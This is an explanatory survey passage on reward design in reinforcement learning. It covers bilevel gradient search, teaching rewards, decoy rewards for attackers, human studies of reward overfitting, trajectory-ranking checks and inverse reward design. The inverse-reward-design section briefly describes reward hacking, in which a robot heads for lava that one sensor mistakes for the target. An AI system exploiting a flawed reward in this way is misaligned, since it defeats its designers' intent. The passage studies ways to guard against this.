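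Language models are better at proposing new terms, but that advantage may fade during a search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found diminishing returns from extra rounds of language-model search. Its explanation is that most of the rewards are weighted sums, and that later rounds mainly tune the weights. Gradient methods were designed to tune weights, so combining them with language models seems natural.

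### How much data does bilevel search need?

Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they describe as the first bound on how many samples of experience a bilevel method needs. Their method needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples to reduce the error to $\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, reduced this to $\epsilon^{-2}$. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as many samples under the older bound and about 100 times as many under the newer one. Neither bound predicts how many samples a particular task will need, because the constants can be very large.

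Both methods avoid the Hessian. Saxena and colleagues do so by adding an entropy bonus to the inner problem, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random. A temperature $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then has an exact formula, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, including the bonus. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

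$$\nabla_\phi \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\nabla_\phi Q(s,a) - \nabla_\phi V(s)}{\tau}$$

where $V(s)$ is the corresponding value of the state before the agent has chosen an action. The gradient of $Q$ turns out to be simple too. It is the discounted sum of the gradients of the reward along the agent's future path. The agent can therefore learn it in the same way as an ordinary value function, by putting the gradient of the reward in the place of the reward.

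The formula is exact only if the policy network can represent this ideal policy. Otherwise, the gradient contains an error that more data will not remove.

The guarantee is also limited, because it ensures only that the outer gradient becomes small. This happens at the best reward, but also at a mediocre local peak or on a plateau. Gaur and colleagues assume the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be zero only where the outer objective is at its best. Saxena and colleagues do without this condition, so their result covers more problems but guarantees less about the quality of the final reward. They also don't require the inner problem to have a single best solution, as an earlier method did. They assume instead that training consistently selects one of the solutions.

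Their main application is learning a reward from human preferences between pairs of episodes. In this case the outer objective depends on the reward directly as well as through the policy, which adds a term to the gradient but leaves the rest of the calculation the same.

### Greedy updates can be slow

Online methods usually choose each reward update for its effect on the next policy update. Devidze analyses a simple version in which a teacher already knows a good target policy and designs rewards to lead a learner towards it. The teacher can give each action any reward between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The learner takes the action with the highest reward, breaking ties at random.

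Devidze's criterion favours rewards that support better actions given the learner's current policy. If the learner chooses evenly among its remaining actions, those better than its current average get the maximum reward, and those that are worse get the minimum.

Suppose a state has four actions, with values of 0, −1, −10 and −100. The average is about −28, so only the worst action gets the minimum reward, and the learner drops it. The average of the other three is about −3.7, so the next update removes only the action with value −10. A third update removes the action with value −1. With 100 actions spread out in this way, the process would take 99 updates. It would be much quicker with evenly spaced values, because each update would remove about half of the remaining actions.

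This worst case is part of Devidze's proof that the learner reaches the target after a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions. The proof also requires the dropped actions to keep their low rewards, which the criterion alone does not ensure because it gives no weight to actions the learner never takes.

The slowness comes from the criterion, since a teacher who knows the best action could give the maximum reward to that action alone and finish in one update. In another experiment in the thesis, a Q-learning agent in a gridworld of 49 cells needed 20,570 episodes to reach 95% of the available reward, but only 15 with potential-based shaping that used the true optimal value of each state. Anyone who can calculate those values has already solved the task, so a designer who is still looking for a good policy can't take this shortcut and has to use rewards that are only a little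 ahead of the learner.

Changing the reward too often causes a different problem, because the learner's objective keeps changing. In the experiments with the adaptive method, Devidze updated the policy every two episodes and the reward every five to keep learning stable. There is little theory about how to choose these rates.

### Ties and sudden jumps

The implicit gradient assumes that a small change in the reward produces a small change in the trained policy. This can fail even for a single decision. Suppose action A earns $\phi$, action B earns 0.5, and the designer wants A. A fully trained agent always takes B if $\phi$ is below 0.5 and A if it is above. The fitness therefore jumps at 0.5 and is constant on either side, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. At 0.5 the actions tie, and the fitness depends on which one the agent happens to choose.

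An entropy bonus turns the jump into a smooth S-shaped curve. With $\tau = 0.1$, the agent takes A about 0.7% of the time at $\phi = 0$ and 1.8% of the time at $\phi = 0.1$, so there is a slope to follow. With $\tau = 0.01$, the slope at $\phi = 0$ is far too small to measure. A higher temperature makes the search easier but leaves the final policy more random. The curve is also flat at both ends, and a task with thousands of decisions combines many such curves. The outer problem is therefore usually non-convex: it can have plateaus and several peaks, so following the gradient may not lead to the best reward.

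*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies ties between equally rewarding routes in a setting inspired by computer security. A defender places decoy rewards in a network to divert an attacker, who then takes the most rewarding route. In the paper's gridworld example, the attacker can reach a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2, and the defender can put a decoy worth up to 1 on the way to the second. If the decoy is worth the full 1, both routes are worth 3. The defender's payoff is then 1 if the attacker chooses the route with the decoy and 0 otherwise. A standard bilevel solution assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, so it gives a payoff of 1.

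The remedy is to choose rewards away from the boundary where the best policy changes. With a budget of 1.2, the defender could make the decoy route worth 3.2, compared with 3 for the alternative. The attacker would then choose the decoy even if the defender had misjudged its appeal, as long as the error was less than 0.2. Wu and colleagues call this an interior-point allocation. They prove that one exists whenever the defender can reach the best possible payoff, assuming ties are broken in the defender's favour, without using the whole budget. In the original example, reaching that payoff takes the whole budget, so none is left for a margin.

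An interior-point allocation only has to rule out ties between outcomes that differ for the defender. If two routes pass through the same decoy and reach the same goal, no reward on the decoy can break a tie between them, but the defender doesn't care which one the attacker takes.

A margin also helps with imperfect agents. Wu and colleagues model an agent that sometimes takes worse actions by giving it an entropy bonus with temperature $\tau$. They prove that the defender keeps at least this fraction of the best payoff:

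$$1 - \frac{2\tau \log |\mathcal{A}|}{b(1-\gamma)}$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, and $b$ is the gap in return between the agent's best deterministic policies and the next best one. With five actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, a temperature equal to 1% of the gap could reduce the payoff by up to 32%, and above about 3% of the gap the bound guarantees nothing. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the formula shows why a designer should prefer a reward that clearly separates good policies from bad ones, especially if training might stop before reaching the optimum.

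### Limits on what the designer can change

In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) build such a separation into the problem. The designer has an existing reward and a list of actions that the agent must not take in certain states. The designer may change any reward, but every deterministic policy within $\epsilon$ of the highest return under the new reward must avoid those actions in the states it visits. The aim is to keep the total size of the changes small while the agent still does well under the original reward.

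This is hard to compute. If the designer wants one particular policy, an efficient algorithm can find an approximately lowest-cost change, but here the designer would accept any admissible policy, and there can be an enormous number of them. With two permitted actions in each of 50 states, there are about $10^{15}$. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for every case almost certainly doesn't exist. The problem remains NP-hard even if the designer would accept a cost nearly $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}$ times the minimum, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. It becomes easy if actions don't influence which state comes next, because the designer can then treat each state separately.

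Devidze limits the number of states that can have a nonzero reward, so that people can read and check the result. In the 49-cell gridworld, the method could use the goal and five other states. It placed rewards at the doorways between the rooms, and the agent reached 95% of the available reward after 822 episodes. Shaping in every cell took 15 episodes, and the original reward took about 25 times as long as the limited one.

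## What happens when experts edit rewards by hand?

Most designers revise rewards by hand instead of calculating gradients. Booth and colleagues studied what can go wrong with this approach. They tested thousands of rewards by computer to see whether a reward that works for one learner also works for another, and they watched 30 people design a reward for the same task.

Both studies use a version of the hungry-thirsty gridworld with 200-step episodes. A reward is again four numbers, and the score is the number of steps without hunger across all of training.

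### Does the best reward stay best when the learner changes?

Booth and colleagues borrow the idea of overfitting from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training data well and still do badly on new data. A reward $R_1$ is overfitted to a learner $\mathcal{A}_1$ if some other reward $R_2$ does worse with that learner but better on average over a wider range $D$ of learners:

$$\mathbb{E}[F(\mathcal{A}_1(R_1))] > \mathbb{E}[F(\mathcal{A}_1(R_2))] \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A} \sim D}[F(\mathcal{A}(R_1))] < \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A} \sim D}[F(\mathcal{A}(R_2))]$$

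The range can include different environments, algorithms and settings. In the quadratic example, the reward tuned for a learner that takes a single step was overfitted in this sense.

One set of experiments varied the settings of a single algorithm, Q-learning. The researchers trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes on each of 5,196 rewards. Each number in a reward was one of nine values between −1 and 1. They compared discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25.

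Another set of experiments compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C (a policy gradient method like PPO) and DDQN (a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks). Training a neural network takes minutes, so these experiments used only 107 rewards, all written by participants in the human study.

| Learners compared | Same best reward? | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | No | 0.07 |
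| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | No | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | No | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | No | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | Yes | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | No | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | No | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | No | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | No | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | No | −0.06 |

The best reward changed in nine of the ten comparisons. In the exception, PPO and A2C both did best with the reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise.

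The last column shows Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two learners put the rewards in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the two learners agree on which of two rewards is better about 53.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because each score averages only ten runs. Repeating the experiment with the same learner would show how much is noise.

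The researchers repeated the most striking cases. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, it led to about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 at 0.99. Another reward had scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still very large, although it shrank, as is likely when researchers pick out the largest gap they can find.

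They also retested the leading rewards for each Q-learning setting. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the winner for a setting beat a leading reward from another setting. Both exceptions involved the same reward, which gave 0.5 when the agent was not hungry and −0.05 when it was. This reward had won at a discount factor of 0.99, and in the retest it did at least as well as the original winners at 0.8 and 0.5. So the best reward depends less on the discount factor than it appears from the table. But at the higher learning rate, the same reward scored about 54,000, while the winner for that setting scored about 77,000.

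### Thirty people design a reward

The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates from four US research universities. Booth and colleagues call them experts, but passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify.

Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings in a programming notebook. During training, the notebook plotted the true score, the return under the participant's own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. Participants could also watch a trained agent. They had to train at least three agents and think aloud as they worked, and the ten with the best-performing submissions would earn a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with the original 6 × 6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4 × 4 grid.

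Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two people kept their first. All but one added hints to the reward, such as a bonus for not being thirsty, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward.

The researchers tested the submitted rewards with value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy directly from the rules of the game, so a failure comes from the reward or the chosen discount factor rather than unlucky training. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submissions led to a policy as good as the one from the plain reward, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The locations changed at random with each new agent, so a participant could easily see a reward succeed in an easy layout and never test it in a hard one.

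The figure for overfitting is less certain. Booth and colleagues trained new policies on each participant's rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a submission as overfitted if a reward the participant had tried and rejected scored at least 20,000 more than the submitted one with at least one of the three algorithms. This happened to 15 of the 22 people (68%) who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easy layout. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

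A gap of 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, however, is only four steps per episode. With three algorithms and several rejected rewards per person, chance could produce some gaps of that size. The test also leaves out the participant's own algorithm, so it can't distinguish a reward that suited that algorithm unusually well from one that was a poor choice. The paper's appendix uses a stricter measure, which compares averages over all three algorithms, and reports overfitting in 11 of 24 people (46%).

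### Scoring moments instead of totals

The recordings suggest why so many rewards failed even with perfect optimisation. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues call the ranking approach myopic and point out that Knox and Stone had found the same habit in non-experts who train agents by giving feedback.

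One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and that having both was worst. This was the resulting reward:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

Each number looks reasonable on its own, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

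A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose that thirst always returns ten steps after a drink, that food and water are nine moves apart, and that there is no discounting. A round trip takes 20 steps. The agent walks to the food for nine steps at 0.3 per step, eats once for 1.0, walks back thirsty for nine steps at −1.0 per step, and drinks for 0.3. The total is −5.0. If the agent stays at the water for those 20 steps, it earns 0.3 per step, or 6.0 in total, but it never eats, so its fitness is zero.

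Whether a reward works also depends on the distance between the food and the water. Another participant's reward gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. In the simplified game, staying at the water earns 0.5 per step. If the food is three moves away, the agent can eat seven times before it gets thirsty, and the trip earns about 0.63 per step. If the food is nine moves away, the trip earns only 0.28 per step. Booth and colleagues found the same pattern in the real game, where this reward worked with food and water in adjacent corners but not in opposite ones. The participant had noticed this danger during the session, remarking that such an agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food".

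A reward that ranks the states can still work. The winning reward from the 2009 search also gives a hungry agent more when it is not thirsty, but its values for both hungry states are slightly negative. Over the same 20 steps at the longer distance, staying at the water then earns a total reward of −0.20 and the trip earns −0.05, so the trip is better.

### What the survey asked

The 92% figure for trial and error comes from a separate survey of 24 people who worked at the AI research divisions of two large companies and at two US universities. All of them had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 said they had used trial and error to refine their most recent one.

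The paper doesn't contain the 89% figure that people also quote for practitioners who call their own rewards sub-optimal. The closest question asked whether they had seen suboptimal behaviour after training, and it allowed several answers. Seven people had changed the reward to close a loophole, 13 had changed it because performance had stalled, and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings for that reason. Four answered no. The first three options received 31 of the 35 ticks (89%), but at most 20 of the 24 people (83%) chose at least one of them. A policy can also behave badly because of the algorithm, so even those answers don't show that people considered their rewards sub-optimal.

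Respondents to the same survey also reported how they evaluated their rewards. Eighteen watched the agent after training and 15 plotted a performance measure, but only two used the reward to score example trajectories, which are recorded or imagined runs of behaviour.

### Checking a reward against ranked trajectories

Knox, a co-author of the study, recommends scoring examples as the main check. The designer takes two trajectories, one clearly better than the other, and adds up the reward for each to see whether the better one gets the higher total, all without training a policy. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a car that earns 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. If it drives for four steps and then crashes, it earns 3, while a parked car earns 0. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applied this check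 to nine published rewards, and seven gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked.

A harder version of the check adds risk. Suppose a successful drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. These values rank the outcomes correctly, but a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 4, so it beats staying parked. Under this reward, driving is better unless the car crashes on at least one trip in six. According to the paper's rough estimates, none of the nine published rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk teenage driver before driving beat staying parked, although one of the nine was for a racing game.

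A severe crash penalty can lead a learner that still drives badly to never move, because staying still earns it more reward than driving. The paper suggests starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

Booth and colleagues recommend keeping two rewards, one that defines the task and another that helps the learner, which the designer can tune like any other training setting. The second reward may still be overfitted to one learner, but the designer can replace it for a new learner without redefining the task. Knox also advises plotting the return under both rewards. If the return rises under the second but falls under the first, the second reward is making the policy worse at the task.

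Under this arrangement, trial and error is still a sensible way to tune the hints. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* also accepts changing the task reward when watching a policy has changed the designer's mind about what counts as good behaviour. It objects to changing the definition of the task merely because it is hard for one algorithm to learn.

### Tests of the ranking check

Two later studies, involving some of the same researchers, tested the check on practitioners. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a Kendall correlation between a person's ranking of trajectories and the ranking by return. In the driving example, most people would rank the parked car above the policy with a 10% risk of crashing, but the reward ranks them the other way round. Success and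 certain crash are the other two options, which makes six pairs. The reward gets the other five pairs right, so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Eleven practitioners had to choose the better of two rewards for the hungry-thirsty task, using a ranking of 12 trajectories from a supposed domain expert. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and the ranked examples, and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. However, the experiment favoured the method because the researchers had produced the "expert" ranking from the true performance measure.

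In a more realistic follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. The preferences came from a person who had compared pairs of video clips. Six participants saw the alignment score after every change, and five saw only the returns for each pair of clips. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group that saw the score and 20% for the group that saw only returns.

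The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The second group's standard error was also 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked as well, the average would have doubled. The score also saved little work, as participants who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

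The score also doesn't measure how easy a reward is to learn from. The 2025 paper proves that potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged when the compared trajectories start from the same distribution of states. Two rewards can therefore get the same score even if one takes far longer to train on.

Neither study tests whether designers would do better if they tried each reward on several learners. Booth and colleagues don't recommend this, though their definition of overfitting suggests it. The 2025 study trained three related algorithms on every reward, but only to decide which choices to count as correct. For a designer, trying three learners would roughly triple the compute needed for each round.

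## What does a written reward reveal about what its designer wanted?

If a designer tests a reward for the hungry-thirsty task only with food and water in adjacent corners, that reward is good evidence of what they wanted in that layout, but much weaker evidence of what they wanted in others. Inverse reward design therefore uses both the written (proxy) reward and the environment the designer had in mind to infer which true rewards the designer might have meant.

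Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the idea with an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. She rewards it for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't anticipate lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into it. There was no lava in training, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have led to the same behaviour there. The robot's good behaviour in training is therefore no evidence that the engineer considers lava safe.

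In the lecture slides *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell (2017) compares reward design to computer security. A programmer who wants to keep dangerous text out of a system can list the forbidden characters, or list the permitted ones and reject everything else. Adding a penalty for every hazard is like the first method, which fails whenever the list is incomplete, while inverse reward design is closer to the second.

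### How a designer chooses a proxy

The method needs a model of how people choose the rewards they write. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each trajectory $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on dirt, grass and lava. (In the discussion of two-level optimisation, $\phi$ stood for the reward's parameters.) A reward is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature, and a trajectory's return is the weighted sum $w^\top\phi(\xi)$.

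Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights of the proxy reward, $w^*$ the weights of the true reward and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment. The central assumption is that a proxy is likely to the extent that it produces behaviour of high true value in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\xi$ comes from the policy trained on $\tilde{w}$ in $\tilde{M}$. The proxy determines the robot's behaviour and the true reward measures how good that behaviour is, so the two rewards need not look alike, just as an optimal reward need not resemble the fitness.

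The number $\beta$ expresses how reliable the designer is. If one proxy leads to behaviour worth 2 more than another under the true reward, the designer is $e^{2\beta}$ times as likely to write the better one. With $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, with $\beta = 1$ they are about 7 times as likely to write the better proxy, and with $\beta = 3$ about 400 times.

In this model, the designer tries to solve the optimal reward problem and roughly succeeds, but only for the training environment. This demands much less of the designer than writing a reward that works everywhere.

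### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule reverses the model. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate true reward, $P(w)$, by the probability that a designer who wanted that reward would have written this proxy. The result is the posterior distribution:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

The vector $\tilde{\phi}$ holds the average features of the policy trained on the proxy. The normaliser $\tilde{Z}(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, each with its own average features. Dividing by it turns the exponentials into probabilities.

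For example, suppose the designer could have written only two proxies. In training, one leads the robot along a dirt path and the other over a grassy shortcut. The designer wrote the dirt-path proxy. The table compares two candidates for the true reward, with $\beta = 1$.

| Candidate | Value of dirt path | Value of short cut | Probability of writing the dirt-path proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 88% |
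| B | 105 | 106 | 27% |

B gives a high value to both routes but slightly prefers the short cut, so a designer who wanted B would probably have written the other proxy. The normaliser accounts for this. Without it, B would look far more likely than A, because $e^{105}$ is much larger than $e^5$. If A and B were equally likely to begin with, the posterior probability of A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. With $\beta = 3$ it would be about 95%.

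People interpret language in a similar way, by considering what else the speaker could have said. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of hearing that some of the apples are red. The listener concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

This makes the list of alternatives important. If the designer in the example had not thought of a proxy for the short cut, their choice of the dirt path would not show whether they wanted A or B. *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* summarises work on what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person chose from. That work excludes cases where the person's choice is missing from the robot's list, on the grounds that the robot can recognise this and fall back on a safe policy.

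The normaliser also makes the calculation hard. A real designer could write infinitely many proxies, and finding the behaviour each one leads to requires solving a planning problem. Many statistical methods can ignore a constant that is the same for every candidate, but $\tilde{Z}(w)$ differs between candidates. Statisticians call such problems doubly intractable.

### Two approximations

One solution is to sample a limited number of alternative proxies, $w_1$ to $w_N$, and add up only those. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the approximation as

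$$\hat{Z}(w) = \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_i)$$

where $\phi_i$ holds the features of the behaviour that proxy $w_i$ leads to. The program has to work out each $\phi_i$ only once, and can reuse it for every candidate. The extra term at the front uses $\phi_w$, the features of the behaviour that is best under the candidate $w$ itself. Including it improved the results, probably because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour has a higher value under $w$ than the one that maximises it.

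The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp(w^\top \phi(\xi))\, d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

With this change, the posterior is the same as in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The program first computes how the robot would behave in training under the proxy, then treats that behaviour as $\beta$ demonstrations by the designer, with a larger $\beta$ for a more reliable designer.

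The designer doesn't have to demonstrate the task, which is useful when they can't perform it themselves. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot arm with seven joints, which no person could control by setting each motor directly. But this approximation compares the proxy's behaviour with every possible trajectory, including many that no sensible proxy would produce.

### Should the robot cross the lava?

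Neither approximation gives any information about the lava weight. No training trajectory contains lava, so changing that weight changes neither the numerator nor the denominator of the fraction. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior.

If, however, the robot could have reached grass in training but avoided it, a large positive weight on grass becomes unlikely, because a designer who wanted the robot on the grass would have written a proxy reward that sent it there. The size of the penalty may remain uncertain, since a small one and a large one can both keep the robot away.

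Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, as on dirt, and stepping on lava adds either 0 or −6, with equal probability. The robot can reach the target in four steps by crossing one lava cell, or in eight by going around.

| How the robot plans | Route across lava | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the proxy literally | −4 | −8 | Lava |
| Maximises the expected return | −7 | −8 | Lava |
| Maximises the worst-case return | −10 | −8 | Detour |

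The expected return across the lava is the average of −4 and −10. A planner that maximises it treats the lava weight as if it were known to be −3, its average. With a prior centred on 0, the average weight would be 0 and the robot would do exactly what the literal planner does, so inferring the uncertainty makes no difference unless the planner also uses it.

The worst-case planner avoids the lava because one of the plausible rewards makes crossing it worse than the detour. But if the detour took 12 steps, the planner would cross too.

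The program draws a set of rewards from the posterior and chooses the trajectory whose lowest return across the set is highest. Hadfield-Menell notes that, depending on the number of draws, this roughly optimises a low percentile of the possible returns, known in finance as value-at-risk. With 19 draws, the lowest value falls at the 5th percentile on average, and with 99 draws at the 1st. More draws therefore make the robot more cautious, even though the posterior hasn't changed.

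The same method can guard against reward hacking. Suppose two sensors recognised the target in training, so weights of 10 and 0 on their readings worked just as well as 0 and 10. Later, the robot finds a lava cell that only the first sensor identifies as the target. If the proxy relies on that sensor, the literal planner values the cell at 10. The worst-case planner values it at 0, because the designer might have meant to reward the second sensor's reading. A target that both sensors recognise is worth 10 under either weighting, so the worst-case planner sends the robot there instead.

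### Why worst-case planning needs a reference point

The worst-case rule has a technical flaw. Suppose the program has drawn two possible rewards. Under the first, route 1 is worth 10 and route 2 is worth 8. Under the second, they are worth 1 and 2. The worst case is 1 for route 1 and 2 for route 2, so the robot takes route 2.

Adding 100 to both values under the second reward leaves route 2 ahead by the same amount under that reward. But the worst cases become 10 for route 1 and 8 for route 2, so the robot takes route 1. The constant is arbitrary. Shifting the features in the training environment by a fixed amount adds a different constant to the return under each sampled reward, yet Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a shift leaves the posterior unchanged.

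The remedy is to measure every return relative to something. The planner subtracts a reference value $c_i$ for each sampled reward $w_i$:

$$\max_{\xi}\, \min_i \left(w_i^\top \phi(\xi) - c_i\right)$$

If route 2 is the reference, route 1 is worth 2 more under the first reward and 1 less under the second, and adding a constant to either reward doesn't change these differences. Route 1's worst case is therefore −1, compared with 0 for route 2. The lava example did not need this correction because both possible rewards gave the same value to any lava-free route.

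The choice of reference affects behaviour because the robot leaves the reference only for something better under every sampled reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three options. A very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is if the reference is the starting state. It tries to behave as it would have in training if the reference is the average features from training. The third option compares each trajectory with all the others available. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test environments.

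They also compared two ways of taking the worst case. The planner can find the worst reward for the whole trajectory or for each step separately. Suppose one sampled reward penalises lava by 6 and another penalises ice by 6. A route that crosses one cell of each loses 6 by the first method and 12 by the second. The second method is more pessimistic but was substantially more robust. It only needs each dangerous terrain to be penalised in at least one sample, whereas the first may need a single sample that penalises all of them.

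### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a gridworld based on the story of the engineer. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, apart from the target. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared how often the robot's trajectory touched lava when it used each of the two approximations and when it took the proxy literally.

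In two simple conditions, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain or sensor reading. One tested for side effects, with lava that was absent from training. The other tested for reward hacking, with two sensors whose readings matched in training but differed for lava. The researchers chose the proxy rewards at random. In both, the robot entered lava less often with inverse reward design than when it optimized the proxy literally.

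Two harder conditions removed the lava feature and instead gave the robot 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the researchers turned these values into a proxy reward in two ways.

In the raw-observation version, a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of the training terrains maps the 50 numbers to these values. It also gives lava an arbitrary value. Inverse reward design can detect the problem because matching the average values of the three training terrains puts only three constraints on 50 weights, so many rewards that fit those terrains would also penalise lava. The results were much the same as in the simple conditions.

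In the classifier version, a program first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigned a value to each label. There was no label for lava, so every lava cell received one of these three. This version was considerably harder for all the methods, because a map contains several lava cells and a single one labelled as target can be enough to attract the robot. If each of five lava cells had a 20% chance of being labelled as target, there would be a 67% chance that at least one was.

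Inference was also harder. The training behaviour now depended on the labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. The program had to find a linear reward that reproduced this behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that reward was. In the raw-observation version the proxy was already linear, so finding a linear reward was easy.

The paper shows the rates as bars without printing their values. The vertical axis runs to 40% for the simple conditions and 80% for the harder ones, so bar heights can't be compared directly between the two charts.

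These results show that the method can work, but the test favoured it. The researchers chose the planning method after a preliminary comparison on the side-effect and hacking tasks. The experiments measured only whether the robot touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. Because the only baseline was the literal planner, the experiments don't show whether inverse reward design does better than a simple rule to avoid terrain that looks unfamiliar.

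### The cost of caution

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Suppose the unknown cell in the earlier example adds either −6 or 20, with equal probability. Crossing it has an expected return of 3, compared with −8 for the detour. The worst case for crossing is still −10, so the robot takes the detour.

Later work has handled this in different ways. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines proxies written for separate environments, maximises the expected return. A robot doing this would cross the cell here, but also the lava in the original example. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) keeps the cautious approach and describes much the same options, including taking the worst case for each state or trajectory and comparing with baseline features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that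 the robot would ultimately need to ask the designer questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) added them.

The inference also takes a lot of computation because, with sampled proxies, the program has to solve a new planning problem for every candidate true reward. That is feasible in a small gridworld, but in the Meta-World button task, where Eureka used a million training steps for each reward, 10,000 candidates would require ten billion steps. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* reduces the work by using a specialised motion planner to find one optimal trajectory for each proxy. Hadfield-Menell's 2021 thesis still lists as future work using learning to speed up the sampling method so that it could handle larger problems.

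### When the prior leaves out the true reward

Bayesian inference can only redistribute probability among the rewards in its prior. If none of them is close to the true reward, the posterior will be wrong even if the program computes it exactly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue. In their Lavaland pictures, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow, which on a screen is red plus green. If the reward is a weighted sum of the three colours with no constant term, then a reward that penalises lava heavily and grass slightly must also penalise the target heavily. A prior over such rewards therefore excludes the engineer's true reward, which favours the target.

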